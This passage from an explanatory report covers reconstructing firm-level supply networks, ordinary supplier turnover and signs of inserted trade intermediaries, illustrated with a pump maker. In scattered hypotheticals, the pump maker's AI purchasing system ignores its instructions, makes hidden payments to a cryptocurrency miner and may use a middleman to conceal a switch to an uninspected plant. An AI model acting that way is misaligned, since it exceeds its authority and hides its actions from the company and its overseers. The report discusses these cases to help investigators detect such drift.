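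Other data can narrow the list of possible links. In one European country, two firms that spent more than 30 seconds a day on the phone with each other, on average, had about a 90 percent chance of being supplier and customer, but telephone companies do not publish such records. Listed companies' sales figures are public, and trading partners' sales tend to rise and fall together, but so do those of many unconnected firms. A method based on this pattern reached F-scores of only 0.2 to 0.3.

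### How closely do reconstructed networks resemble real ones?

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) made the largest attempt so far in *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*. They built an American network of 6.46 million firms and 340 million links from two public sources, an input-output table with 24 sectors and the Census Bureau's counts of firms by sector and size. They made a random draw for each of about 40 trillion possible links, using probabilities from a sector-aware formula like Ialongo's, and then assigned link values. The whole job took about four hours on one workstation.

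The firms in this network are synthetic, each with a size drawn at random from its Census bracket, so none of them represents a named company such as the pump maker. The number of links also follows from how the network was built. Bhattathiripad and Veetil assumed that firms have 50 suppliers on average, which gives about 323 million links. Further steps, such as ensuring that every firm had at least two suppliers and two customers, added the rest.

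The test is whether the method produces the right overall pattern. Its reconstruction of Japan's network, made without any data on links, has about the same proportion of firms with very many customers as the real network. That is impressive given so little information, but it does not show that any particular link is right. Individual links can't be tested because the firms in the reconstruction are invented.

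The method may also work better for some industries than others. It gives each firm a single size as both buyer and seller, and bases that size only on sales to other firms, because the network leaves out households. Only about 15 percent of health care's receipts count toward size. The method therefore treats a hospital that earns most of its money from patients as a small buyer, even though the pump maker sells to hospitals both directly and through its distributors.

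Devetak and Mandel checked their results against the real Hungarian network. Adding input-output data gave an almost perfect match to the flows between industries, but none of their methods reproduced the way links are distributed among firms or recovered the firms' systemic risk. A firm's systemic risk is the share of the economy's output that would be lost if that firm disappeared, counting the damage to its customers, its suppliers and firms further away. It depends on exactly who relies on whom, so it can differ greatly between two networks with identical totals. An earlier test in Ecuador had similarly mixed results. The estimated link values had a similarity of 0.928 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, but the similarity was only about 0.5 on a measure of each firm's influence on the rest of the economy.

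*Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (Fessina, Cimini and colleagues, 2026) claims more success with industry-level data. It also uses Ecuador's records, and the two results may differ because of the country or the details of the model. For a single firm such as the pump maker, relying on a systemic-risk estimate from a reconstructed network would be unwise until researchers know when such estimates are accurate.

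Pairs of firms that buy from each other are much rarer in reconstructed networks than in real ones. Ng, Mungo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic supply networks*, generated a Hungarian-style network of 100,000 firms that closely matched many published statistics. However, only 0.7 percent of its links ran in both directions, compared with 3 to 5 percent in real networks. Its firms' partners were also less likely to trade with each other, with an average clustering score of 0.10 against 0.19 to 0.28. In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's American network, about 0.1 percent of links are two-way, compared with 3 percent in a sample of real American links. Two-way links are too rare because the methods assume that links are independent, so a firm is no more likely to buy from a supplier that is also its customer. An investigator who used such a network to judge how unusual a two-way relationship is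 would therefore find ordinary ones suspicious.

How researchers fill gaps can also change their conclusions. In *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network*, Rolf, Inoue and Lang (2026) mapped 197,000 links between companies in the car industry, but their source named the product on only 6 percent of them, so they estimated the rest. They then simulated the failure of a major supplier under two rules about which companies could replace it. The stricter rule, which required a replacement to make a similar product, led to four to five times as much damage as the looser one. That ratio ranged from 1.2 to 18 when they filled in the missing products differently or changed how similar a product had to be.

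### What a threshold removes

Many datasets leave out small links on purpose. Bhattathiripad and Veetil tested the effect on their six reconstructed economies, which include Japan, Britain and Denmark, by removing every link worth less than 1 percent of the buyer's spending. Those links accounted for 88 to 99 percent of second-order reach, meaning the customers of a firm's customers, and more than 96 percent of third-order reach. A map of major suppliers therefore keeps most of a firm's immediate connections but misses nearly all of the more distant ones.

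The researchers assigned the values in these networks themselves, using a rule that spreads each firm's spending as evenly as the totals allow, so the percentages may differ in real economies. But part of the effect follows from arithmetic, because no buyer can have more than 100 suppliers that each receive at least 1 percent of its spending. The threshold would therefore delete at least half of the pump maker's 200 suppliers, and more if its spending is concentrated on a few. Hungary's lower reporting threshold brought many such small links into its tax records. Bacilieri and colleagues compared complete tax records with datasets that have gaps and found that missing data bias several important properties of a network.

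Small links matter especially to an investigator because a company may try a new supplier with a small order before it commits, and a purchasing system that had begun to ignore its instructions might do the same. If the pump maker spends $200 million a year on supplies, a 1 percent threshold would hide any new supplier until the pump maker was paying it $2 million a year.

### Links that companies publish themselves

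An outsider can look for mentions of a missing link instead of guessing at it. Köse and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to read 170 million archived web pages from semiconductor firms and pick out statements about suppliers, customers, partners and owners. In a sample that people checked, 88 percent of the pages the model marked as describing a business relationship did describe one, and the model found 70 percent of all the pages that described one.

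The researchers compared the supply links they found on websites with those in S&P's Capital IQ. For the companies in both datasets, the websites yielded 1,692 links and S&P listed 3,031, but only 380 appeared in both. About 78 percent of the website links were therefore missing from S&P, as were about 87 percent of S&P's links from the websites.

The small overlap between the two sources gives a rough idea of how much both miss. S&P contains 380 of the 1,692 links found in web pages. If each source were a random sample of the same set of links, S&P would contain about 22 percent of all links, which puts the total at around 13,500. Together the two sources have 4,343, or about a third. This estimate could be too low because well-known relationships are more likely to appear in both sources. It could also be too high because errors in matching names, false links and a difference in dates (S&P's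 data go back to 1996 and the web pages only to 2015) reduce the overlap.

A link taken from a company's own website names an actual partner, so it is better evidence than an estimated probability. Köse and colleagues also argue that likelihood-based methods may recover the overall shape of a network but cannot reliably measure how much one specific firm depends on another. However, companies choose which partners to mention on their websites. The pump maker might list its inspected motor plant as a valued partner for years after moving most of its orders elsewhere.

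Anyone using someone else's map should ask which links were observed and which were inferred. One reconstruction listed by Bhattathiripad and Veetil combined 137,811 links from FactSet with 218,259 estimated ones, so about three in five of its links were inferred.

### Typical partners and unusual ones

All the methods that estimate probabilities effectively predict which partners a firm of the pump maker's size, industry and location would normally have. A drifting firm might take on some partners that are abnormal for its kind. Suppose the pump maker's AI system started to pay $5 million a year to a cryptocurrency mining company and no public record named the recipient. A reconstruction would distribute the unexplained $5 million among makers of motors, plastic and circuit boards. The completed map would look more ordinary than the incomplete one, and an outsider who trusted it would have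 less reason to investigate.

Reconstruction is more useful when the unusual link is already visible, because it can estimate how common such links are. If a sector-aware model puts the chance that a pump maker pays a cryptocurrency miner at one in 2,000, an invoice from one is worth a second look, but not much more. Suppose 50,000 companies each have a one-in-2,000 chance of being an ordinary pump maker's partner. The average pump maker would have 25 of these unlikely partners, and if the links were independent, most would have between 15 and 35. A single odd partner is therefore normal, but 60 would be worth explaining.

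Even a count of 60 could have an innocent explanation, because real links are not independent. A pump maker that opens a staff canteen may take on a caterer, a food wholesaler and a kitchen-equipment company as suppliers in the same month. Counts for ordinary firms will therefore vary more than the formula predicts, and an investigator should estimate the normal range from real firms wherever complete data exist.

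A baseline of this kind would not help with the most worrying change at the pump maker. The inspected and uninspected motor plants are in the same Vietnamese city, make the same product and may be about the same size. The models would give them the same probability of supplying the pump maker, because none of the models contains any information about inspections. To find out which plant the pump maker used, an investigator would need a record that named the plant.

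## How many partners does a firm change in an ordinary year?

Even a complete list of the pump maker's suppliers would soon be out of date, because companies constantly change partners for reasons unrelated to drift. An outsider therefore needs to know the ordinary rate of change before drawing conclusions from a new or missing name. The usual measure is link turnover, the share of a firm's partner relationships that begin or end in a period.

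### Turnover in Hungary's tax records

The most detailed measurements come from the Hungarian tax records that Reisch and colleagues studied. They had data from 2014 to 2022 but discarded 2014 because of its poor quality. At first, a firm had to name a supplier only if the VAT on its purchases in a reporting period came to at least 1 million forint. At the standard 27 percent rate, that means purchases of 3.7 million forint, or roughly €10,000. The threshold fell to 100,000 forint of VAT per invoice in July 2018 and to zero in June 2020, so the researchers left 2018 and 2020 out of their yearly comparisons.

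From 2015 to 2017, about 55 percent of the links present in one year were gone the next. New links amounted to 61 percent of the previous year's total, so the network grew slightly.

Part of this turnover probably comes from the reporting threshold. A firm that placed one €11,000 order for packaging this year and several €9,000 orders in separate months next year would appear to have dropped the supplier. About 25 percent of firms also left the network each year, although the closure rate in European statistics is 8 to 13 percent. Many of the missing firms had probably stayed in business without making a reportable sale or purchase.

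Reisch and colleagues then counted only persistent links, those between firms that did business in at least three months out of six. The persistent links that existed in January 2017 survived at a rate of 97.9 percent a month. Over a year that compounds to 0.979¹², or 77.5 percent, so 22.5 percent of the links ended.

The loss rates of 55 and 22.5 percent differ mainly because the three-month rule removes occasional purchases. The rule cut about 78 percent of the links, but those accounted for only 18.5 percent of the money. If the pump maker buys a forklift, its link to the dealer exists one year and not the next. That loss counts toward the 55 percent but not the 22.5 percent, because the link never enters the persistent network.

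If the same share of links survives every month, the half-life is the number of months t after which half of them remain:

0.979ᵗ = ½, so t = ln(½) ÷ ln(0.979) ≈ 33 months

The paper gives a half-life of 13 months for the network as a whole, although a steady loss of 55 percent a year would imply about 10 months.

The persistent network lost about 2.1 percent of its links a month in the earliest period. After June 2020, once firms had to report everything, it lost 3.4 percent a month, or about 34 percent a year. Small links end more often, and the new rule added many of them. But those months also include much of the pandemic, so some of the increase may reflect real disruption.

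### Large firms and large links

Turnover falls sharply with size. From 2015 to 2017, the firms that bought the least lost about 90 percent of their supplier links each year, while the biggest buyers lost about 30 percent. Small sellers lost about 80 percent of their customer links each year, and the largest sellers lost about 30 percent.

The value of a link matters too, but mostly at the bottom of the range. The yearly figures below assume that the monthly rate stays constant:

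| Links in the persistent network | Survive a month (%) | Survive a year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | 61.4 | 0.3 |
| 20th percentile by value | 96.5 | 65 |
| All links | 97.9 | 77.5 |
| Highest value | 98.8 | 87 |

Even among the most valuable links, about one in seven ended within a year. If the pump maker's three distributors behaved like those Hungarian customers, it would lose at least one in about one year out of three. The actual risk is probably lower, because the pump maker cannot easily replace a distributor that brings in a quarter of its revenue, but losing a major customer is still a real possibility in ordinary business.

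When firms in Hungary took on new suppliers, a supplier with twice as many partners as another in its industry was slightly more than twice as likely to be chosen. Firms also added new suppliers roughly in proportion to the number of partners they already had. A large company with high turnover can therefore keep about the same number of suppliers from year to year.

### How long do new relationships last?

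The Hungarian records cover only domestic trade. *Learning and the Value of Trade Relationships* (Monarch and Schmidt-Eisenlohr, 2018) provides better evidence for the pump maker's foreign suppliers. It uses confidential US customs data from 1997 to 2011, and excludes importers whose main business was wholesale or retail, as well as trade between related companies.

In 2011, 57.6 percent of the relationships between American importers and foreign suppliers were new, but they carried only 21.8 percent of the trade. Relationships at least three years old made up 15.6 percent of the total and carried 47.6 percent of the trade. Estimates imply that about 27 percent of relationships in their first year survived into the next, compared with about 47 percent of those in their second year, 57 percent in their third and 70 percent in their seventh. Some relationships that appear to have ended actually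 continued, because a supplier's customs code can change when the supplier moves.

Monarch and Schmidt-Eisenlohr explain the pattern as learning. In their model, an importer can't tell at first whether a new supplier is reliable. A reliable supplier always delivers usable goods, while an unreliable one does so with probability λ. If θ is the share of suppliers that are reliable, then after k successful years the importer believes that its supplier is reliable with probability

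θₖ = θ ÷ (θ + (1 − θ)λᵏ)

For China, the estimates are 0.33 for θ and 0.31 for λ. The importer's confidence in a supplier therefore rises from 33 percent to 61 percent after one good year and 84 percent after two. An importer drops a supplier that delivers unusable goods, and relationships also end for unrelated reasons, at an estimated rate of 37 percent a year for China. As a result, about 34 percent of relationships survive the first year, 46 percent of those survive the second, and 56 percent of the remainder survive the third.

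The researchers chose these values to fit the age pattern, so the fit alone does not confirm the explanation. Old relationships might also last because the two sides have invested in them, as when a motor plant buys tools that make only the pump maker's parts. Monarch and Schmidt-Eisenlohr tested their model on the 2008–09 financial crisis and found that, among relationships of the same age, those with a higher value in the model were more likely to survive. This favors learning over an explanation based on age alone.

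Reisch and colleagues found no such effect of age in Hungary, where a constant rate of loss fitted the persistent network better than one that slowed over time. The three-month rule may explain much of the difference, since it removes suppliers that a firm tries once and drops. New foreign suppliers are usually gone within a year, so it would be normal for a new motor plant to appear in the pump maker's shipping records and be gone a year later.

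Trade between long-standing partners often declines before the relationship ends. Among relationships that lasted six calendar years, trade peaked in the third year and was about 22 percent below the peak by the fifth. It fell even more steeply in the sixth year, but that drop is harder to interpret because many of the relationships would have ended partway through that year.

### How long should an outsider wait?

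Shipping records show an outsider that shipments have stopped, but not whether the relationship has ended. Many suppliers ship rarely even when the relationship is healthy. Flaaen and colleagues found that, among shipper-consignee pairs that had traded in 2018, only 5 percent traded in every month of 2019, while 47 percent traded in one or two months. That 5 percent accounted for more than half of the volume.

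A quarter without shipments is weak evidence that a relationship has ended. If a plant ships to the pump maker in two months of the year, chosen at random, it has a 55 percent chance of shipping nothing in a given quarter and a 23 percent chance of shipping nothing in a given half-year. If it ships in six months of the year, the chance of a quarter without shipments is only 9 percent. An outsider should therefore wait longer before concluding that a relationship has ended when the supplier has shipped less often in the past.

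The Hungarian three-month rule would not work well here, because it would exclude any plant that ships only twice a year. The time of year also matters, because the number of active links in Hungary was lowest in January and highest in December. Comparing December with the following January would make firms appear to lose partners every winter.

### A baseline for the pump maker

The pump maker is a large buyer with 200 suppliers, so the 30 percent loss rate of Hungary's largest buyers is a reasonable starting point. At that rate, it would lose about 60 suppliers a year. If it replaces them all, its supplier lists from two consecutive years will differ by about 120 names, 60 that left and 60 that joined.

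Chance alone would make the number of suppliers a firm loses vary from year to year. If each of 200 suppliers has a 30 percent chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, the firm would lose 60 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6.5. The number of losses would fall between roughly 47 and 73 in 19 years out of 20.

The 30 percent rate is uncertain because it comes from another country, Hungary, and from years when firms there did not report small purchases. Including those purchases would probably raise the rate. At 25 percent the pump maker would lose 50 suppliers a year, and at 40 percent it would lose 80. The pump maker's own history would be a better guide if an outsider had several years of good records. Errors in matching names would also make some suppliers appear to have left when they had not.

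At the same rate, an outsider who could follow only the 40 foreign suppliers would expect 12 losses a year, though the number would usually fall between 6 and 18. One ordinary year could therefore have three times as many losses as another.

A firm can also have a stable core of suppliers that its average rate of loss doesn't show. Suppose 100 of the pump maker's 200 suppliers each have a 10 percent chance of leaving every year and the other 100 each have a 50 percent chance. The pump maker would still lose about 60 in the first year. After five years, about 62 of the original suppliers would remain, compared with 34 if all 200 had a 30 percent chance of leaving each year. Losing 25 of the stable 100 in one year would be far outside the normal range, even if total losses were exactly 60.

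### Why suppliers leave in groups

The range of 47 to 73 assumes that one supplier's departure makes no difference to another's. In practice, the same event often removes several. If ρ is the correlation between any two suppliers' departures, the variance of the yearly total is

n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of suppliers and p is each one's chance of leaving. Suppose ρ is 0.05. If one supplier leaves, the chance that any other leaves rises only from 30 to 33.5 percent. But with 200 suppliers the standard deviation more than triples, to about 21, and the normal range widens to roughly 18 to 102.

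New products and mergers can each lead a firm to change several partners at once. If the pump maker redesigns its pump around a smaller motor, it may replace the makers of the motor, circuit board and housing in the same few months. If it buys a competitor, it might move all its plastics orders to the competitor's molders. Reisch and colleagues put the rate of mergers and splits among Hungarian firms at around 4 percent between 2015 and 2021. If that rate is annual, mergers and splits would affect about eight of the pump maker's 200 suppliers each year.

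Reisch and colleagues also built a simulation that removed links and firms at random. It reproduced the average size of the network but not how much the number of links varied over time. Between the two changes in the reporting threshold, the real variance was about four times the simulated variance, and after the second change it was about 18 times. They attribute the gap to seasonal patterns, which the simulation left out. Seasonal patterns are one reason many links start and stop together.

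The pandemic was a much larger common shock. Flaaen and colleagues found that the number of foreign shippers per American importer was more than 35 percent lower in April 2020 than a year earlier and did not recover until mid-2021. If the pump maker normally received goods from 20 foreign plants in April, a 35 percent fall would have left it with 13. Some of the missing plants had probably only paused shipments, so the drop overstates how many relationships ended.

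By early 2021, furniture imports had recovered to more than 65 percent above their late-2019 level, after adjustment for normal seasonal change and growth. Roughly half of the increase came from pairs of firms that had not traded with each other in late 2019. Importers that switched suppliers mostly found new ones in the same country.

During the financial crisis of 2008–09, American importers cut back mainly on new relationships. They formed 15 percent fewer in 2009 than in 2007, while the number of continuing relationships fell by only 3 percent. An earlier version of the study, Monarch and Schmidt-Eisenlohr's *Learning and the Value of Relationships in International Trade* (2016), found that the crisis had essentially no effect on the survival of long-term relationships. A recession can therefore make a company look unusually loyal to its partners because it is trying fewer new ones.

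A tariff on one country can break many links at once. If 15 of the pump maker's foreign suppliers were in China, a steep tariff on Chinese parts might lead it to replace most of them within a year. Monarch and Schmidt-Eisenlohr simulated a temporary tariff war in which importers forgot everything they had learned about their suppliers. Consumption fell by an average of 5 percent at first and took several years to recover. But the simulation assumes that every relationship has to start again, so it can't predict how many partners a firm would lose to a real tariff.

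### Why relationships end

Many relationships end without a quarrel, because the order is complete, the product is discontinued or the supplier closes. For the others, *How Relationships End* (Burkhart, Macdonald and Bode, 2026) reviews 80 studies published between 1987 and 2025. The causes studied most are poor performance, dissatisfaction and opportunism, which means exploiting a partner's trust or dependence. For example, a motor plant might start using cheaper bearings once a pump maker has no other source of motors. Burkhart and colleagues think the research gives too little weight to outside pressures, so its emphasis on problems between partners does not prove that these cause most endings.

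A single incident rarely ends a relationship. Burkhart and colleagues describe a buildup of stress, which the partners can survive if they trust each other, have invested in the relationship or respond well to problems. The pump maker might forgive one late shipment from its plastics supplier but leave after a year of late shipments, a price increase and a dispute over defective housings. An outside investigator might see only the departure, and perhaps shrinking orders before it.

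A relationship that has ended can also resume. FedEx ended its American air and ground contracts with Amazon in 2019, then signed a new multi-year agreement in May 2025 to deliver some of Amazon's large packages. Someone who compared Amazon's carriers in 2018 with those at the end of 2025 would find FedEx on both lists and miss the break of almost six years.

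## How can an inserted intermediary be detected?

A supplier that disappears from a firm's records may still be supplying it through an intermediary, a firm placed between the original seller and the final buyer. Some intermediaries move the goods through another country, as when a trader in Malaysia receives Chinese motors and ships them on to Georgia. Others change only the paperwork. The motors go straight from the factory to the buyer, but the factory bills the trader and the trader bills the buyer.

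Economists have mostly studied rerouting goods through another country, because importers use it to avoid tariffs and because governments on both sides record the goods. Their methods work well for whole countries and products but much less well for one company.

### Comparing two countries' records

Mirror statistics are two countries' separate records of the same trade flow, compared with each other. If the United States records pump exports to Peru, Peru should record roughly the same imports from the United States. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, measure the difference as

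gap = ln(exports in the seller's records) − ln(imports in the buyer's records)

Suppose the United States records $10 million of infusion pumps sent to Peru in a year, and Peru records $8 million arriving. The gap is ln(10) − ln(8), or 0.22. An importer who understates the value of the pumps to save tax would cause a gap like this, but so would several innocent differences:

- **Timing.** Pumps worth $0.5 million left in December and arrived in January.
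- **Classification.** Peruvian customs officers filed $0.9 million of pumps under the code for another medical device.
- **Freight and insurance.** Many countries include these costs in the value of imports but not of exports. If they add 6 percent, Peru's figure should be higher than the American one, which hides part of the gap.

After the first two corrections, $8.6 million of pumps should have appeared in Peru's records, or $9.1 million with freight and insurance. The remaining gap is 0.13, or about $1.1 million. In practice an outsider rarely knows the size of these corrections.

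An intermediary in a hub can push the gap in the opposite direction by making the final buyer's country appear to import more than the seller's country exported to it. If the pump maker sells $3 million of the pumps to a company in Panama that resells them in Peru, American records may show $7 million going to Peru and $3 million to Panama. Peru may still record $10 million from the United States, because the pumps were made there. Even without any false reporting, the gap is then −0.36.

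### Missing imports in China

Fisman and Wei compared Hong Kong's reported exports to mainland China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, using 1998 data on 1,663 products. Hong Kong's role as a hub was a serious problem for this comparison, because it re-exported more than five times as many foreign goods as it exported of its own. Chinese customs sometimes recorded those foreign goods as Hong Kong's, and the average gap in the sample (exports minus imports) was negative.

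The size of any single gap therefore meant little. But China taxed a product at the same rate whether it came from Hong Kong or only passed through, so customs officers' confusion should have been no worse for heavily taxed products. If importers were cheating, however, the gap should have risen with the tax rate.

Each additional percentage point of tax (the tariff plus value-added tax) widened the gap by about 3 percent. The gap was also larger when similar products had lower taxes, which suggests that importers mislabeled goods as those products. In 1996, within narrow categories of furniture, the average gap was 64 percent higher for the highest-taxed products than for the lowest-taxed. After China made furniture taxes uniform in 1997, the difference shrank to about 3 percent.

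This is persuasive evidence of evasion across many products, but tax rates explained little of the difference between products. An investigator could not use the gap for motors to accuse a particular motor importer.

### Why goods pass through a hub

In a second study, *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2007) examined Hong Kong's role as an intermediary in exports from 29 countries to China between 1996 and 2001. For each product, they calculated the share that went through Hong Kong instead of directly. China charged the same tariff on both routes, so an honest importer had no tax reason to prefer Hong Kong.

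The share of trade that passed through Hong Kong was higher for products with higher tariffs, by 0.29 percentage points for each point of tariff. At the average tariff of 19 percent, that is 5.5 points, or about a quarter of all the trade that passed through Hong Kong. The researchers found no such relationship where most importers were legally exempt from the tariff.

Hong Kong's traders also did the ordinary work of matching buyers with sellers, combining small shipments to save on transport and sorting goods by quality. Sorting matters more for products that vary, such as clothing, than for standardized ones. The researchers found the link with tariffs in both groups, so sorting alone does not explain it.

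However, the estimate of a quarter depends on the method. When the researchers looked only at how each product's share changed with its own tariff, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.17 points. By the same arithmetic, evasion would then account for roughly 9 to 14 percent of the trade through Hong Kong. Even on the highest estimate, about three-quarters of the goods sent through Hong Kong went that way for other reasons.

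### Following one product through Vietnam

After the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, researchers began to look for products that a third country was both buying from China and selling to the United States. If Vietnam's imports of Chinese motors and its exports of motors to the United States rise together, some of the motors may be the same ones with a new label. *The China Wash* (Freund, 2025) applies such a product-level test to Mexico and Vietnam. *Washington's $70 Billion in Lost Protection*, by the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, applies one to 17 countries, looking for products whose direct exports from China to the United States have fallen while the same trade through a third country has grown.

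Such a rise can be a coincidence. In 2021 Vietnam both imported combed wool yarn from China and exported it to the United States. But clothing factories in two provinces used most of the Chinese yarn, and most of the exports came from a Swiss-owned mill in a third. Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, in *Exports in Disguise?*, use this example to argue for a narrower test. For each product and quarter, they calculate

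rerouted share = min(x, m) ÷ x

where x is the value exported to the United States and m is the value imported from China. The smaller of the two is the most that could have passed straight through.

Suppose Vietnam exports $10 million of motors to the United States in a quarter and imports $6 million from China. At the country level, the rerouted share is 60 percent. Now suppose that province A exports $8 million and imports $1 million, while province B exports $2 million and imports $5 million. At most $1 million could have been rerouted within A and $2 million within B, which together make up 30 percent of exports. If only one company both imports and exports motors, and it exports $500,000, the firm-level share is 5 percent.

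The real estimates fell in the same way. Iyoha and colleagues used Panjiva's records of Vietnam's trade and counted a product as rerouted only if its detailed eight-digit code matched on the way in and out:

| Where the product enters and leaves | Share of exports to the US, 2018 (%) | Share of exports to the US, 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in Vietnam | 15.1 | 18.2 |
| The same province | 5.8 | 7.4 |
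| The same firm | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Vietnam's exports to the United States grew by $52.8 billion between 2018 and 2021. Rerouting accounts for 21.1 percent of that growth when measured for the whole country and 8.8 percent by province. Value added in Vietnam accounts for 39.8 percent, and imported materials for the rest. Schulze and Xin (2025) also found in *Demystifying Trade Patterns In A Fragmenting World*, an International Monetary Fund paper, that Vietnam's own production had expanded, perhaps partly because Chinese firms had moved there.

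The firm-level figure is probably too low, because one company can import the goods and a neighbor can export them. In 2021 US Customs found that BGI Group, which traded as US Cabinet Depot, had evaded tariffs on cabinets from a network of Chinese suppliers. All the firms involved operated in a single Vietnamese province. Iyoha and colleagues therefore prefer the province-level measure, though it can wrongly count as rerouting a case where one company imports motors for Vietnamese customers and an unrelated factory nearby exports its own.

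The tariffs' contribution to the rerouting is less certain. In the latest version, the average tariff increase raised the country-level share by 2.6 percentage points and the firm-level share by about 1 point. *Exports in Disguise* (2025), an earlier summary of the same work, reported effects of 5.9 and 0.22 points.

### Relabeling is faster than manufacturing

A company can start relabeling goods within weeks, but assembling products requires machines and workers. Zou and Gong (2026), in *Just passing through?*, used this difference to study 1,360 companies in Vietnam that were already exporting to the United States in 2017. They counted a company as transshipping if, within the same broad product group, it imported finished goods from China, exported finished goods to the United States and imported no parts. If it imported parts or materials and exported finished goods, they counted it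 as processing.

Transshipment rose as soon as the main US tariffs on China took effect in the third quarter of 2018. Companies whose products were heavily exposed to the tariffs imported 29 percent more finished goods from China than less exposed companies, and re-exported 35 percent more. Processing did not measurably change until the United States raised the rate on the largest group of products from 10 to 25 percent in May 2019. By the third quarter of that year, the more exposed companies were importing 66 percent more parts and materials and exporting 98 percent more finished goods.

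Zou and Gong say that their classification never wrongly flags a company, which seems too strong. Their product groups are so broad that a company importing Chinese televisions to sell in Hanoi and exporting lamps to the United States would count as transshipping, because both are electrical goods. Iyoha and colleagues found that broader product codes raised their own estimates by a factor of 1.5 or more. Timing is still a useful clue, since a new Vietnamese supplier that ships finished motors a month after a tariff rise is unlikely to have built a motor factory in that time.

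### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the United States set very different tariffs for different countries. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) acknowledges that these differences "create opportunities for arbitrage and evasion", because a country facing a low tariff can profit by passing on goods from one facing a high tariff. Some companies advertise this service. NDTV's *China Beating US Tariffs* quotes a 2025 post on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that offered to "wash the origin" of wooden flooring and tableware in Malaysia. South Korea's customs agency found 29.5 billion won (about $21 million) of origin fraud in the first quarter of 2025.

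The White House report, published in August 2026, collected estimates from two government and three private sources. The lowest was $34.2 billion a year, according to Eskenazi and Levinson's *White House Targets Tariff-Dodging Transshipment With Heightened Enforcement*. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) reports that the supply-chain company Exiger gave a middle estimate of $75 billion for the year to February 2026.

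The Commerce Department estimated that about $67 billion of Chinese goods reached the United States through Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025. According to bne IntelliNews' *China’s $303bn ‘shadow trade’ exposed as apparent Asia-wide tariff dodge network*, the department matched eight-digit products that entered and left the same local region in the same quarter. Like the similar province-level test of Iyoha and colleagues, this method can count goods that one firm imported and another exported. In Vietnam in 2021, the firm-level figure was about a quarter of the province-level one. At that ratio, only about $16 billion of the $67 billion would have entered and left through a single firm. The ratio may be different in Mexico and India, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on whether products are matched by region or by firm.

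The White House also has a political interest in a large estimate of transshipment, since it is defending its tariffs and asking for stricter enforcement. Arnold & Porter's *White House Transshipment Report Signals Increased Scrutiny* (2026) points out that the White House report changes no tariffs or rules of origin. But Customs is deploying an AI system that compares declared origins with shipping routes and component sources, which an outsider cannot do with public shipping records.

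### The marks of a new middleman

Suppose the pump maker's motors have always arrived from Song Hong, the inspected plant in Vietnam. In June the sender's name changes to Lam Son Trading. Unlike a freight forwarder, Lam Son buys the motors and resells them. The pump maker's purchasing system might be using Lam Son to hide a switch to an uninspected plant, or paying it for no real service. Lam Son could also be an ordinary trading company.

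An outsider could look for five marks, each of which has a lawful explanation:

| Mark | Where to look | Lawful reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lam Son registered shortly before its first shipment | Vietnam's company register | A new tariff led Song Hong's owners to open an export company |
| It has no other customers | Its other shipments | It has just started, or has the right to sell to only one buyer |
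| It shares an address or director with Song Hong | Company registers | Both belong to the same group |
| The goods and ports have not changed | Bills of lading | It pays Song Hong at once and gives the pump maker 90 days to pay |
| It charges more for motors it has not processed | Vietnam's trade records | It holds a local export license and pays for inspections and warranty claims |

**Recent registration** has the best statistical support. Iyoha and colleagues found that firms that first appeared in Vietnam's business survey in 2018 or later accounted for 92 percent of the rise in firm-level rerouting. But this figure doesn't show what share of new firms rerouted goods. Zou and Gong report that new exporters entered on a large scale in 2019, so most of them could have been honest even if nearly all the additional rerouting came from new firms.

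**A lack of other customers** is hard to establish from American records, because some customers hide their names and others receive goods by air. Vietnamese records can help, since the Panjiva data that Zou and Gong used include 18 million sales between firms inside Vietnam. An outsider might find that Lam Son also sells motors to a fan factory in Hanoi.

If Lam Son has the same address as Song Hong, they are probably related companies, unless hundreds of unrelated companies are also registered there, in which case it is probably the office of an accountant or a registration service. A director who also works in the pump maker's purchasing department would be much more serious, because that person could profit from both sides of the deal. Being in the same province as Song Hong means almost nothing. Ten of Apple's suppliers set up in one Vietnamese province, and Samsung has seven factories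 in another.

**Unchanged goods and ports** suggest that Song Hong still makes the motors and only the paperwork has changed. That is less worrying than a change of plant, but an uninspected plant in the same city could ship motors through the same port under the same description. If the motors now arrive from Malaysia, Lam Son may be moving them through another country. This can also be lawful, as long as the importer declares where they were made.

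**The markup** can be measured only if both prices are known. If Song Hong sells a shipment to Lam Son for $720,000 and the pump maker pays Lam Son $792,000, the markup is 10 percent. Credit explains part of it. At an interest rate of 12 percent a year, waiting 90 days for $720,000 costs about $21,000, or 3 percent. The other 7 percent covers other things, such as inspections, insurance or profit. Unlike the American sea records, the Vietnamese records that Iyoha and colleagues used give values, along with buyers and sellers for all forms of transport, but they do not give quantities in standard units. To join the two, an outsider would have to match shipments by name, date and product.

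Companies that reroute goods also have fewer workers relative to their sales. Iyoha and colleagues found that the firms they flagged exported $10,310 more to the United States per worker than other firms in the same industry and year. But any trading company has few workers compared with a factory, so this measure separates traders from manufacturers without showing which traders are dishonest.

The same signs appear when the middleman is on the selling side. If the pump maker stops selling directly to a hospital in Peru and starts selling to a new company in Lima, the new company may have only one product and one supplier. Many countries require a local company to hold the license for a medical device, and a firm set up for that purpose would show the same signs.

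### Why five marks may count as one

Treating the five marks as separate evidence can be misleading. Suppose each mark is three times as common among improper middlemen as among honest ones, and one new middleman in a hundred is improper. If the marks were independent, finding all five would multiply the odds that a middleman is improper by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the probability from 1 percent to 71 percent.

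The five marks are not independent, because one lawful decision can produce all of them. If Song Hong's owners open an export company for an ordinary reason, it will be newly registered, share their address, have few customers at first, ship the same motors from the same port and add a margin. If the five marks always appeared together, they would be no stronger evidence than one of them, and the probability would be only about 3 percent. The true probability is somewhere between that and the figure that assumes independence, but nobody has measured it.

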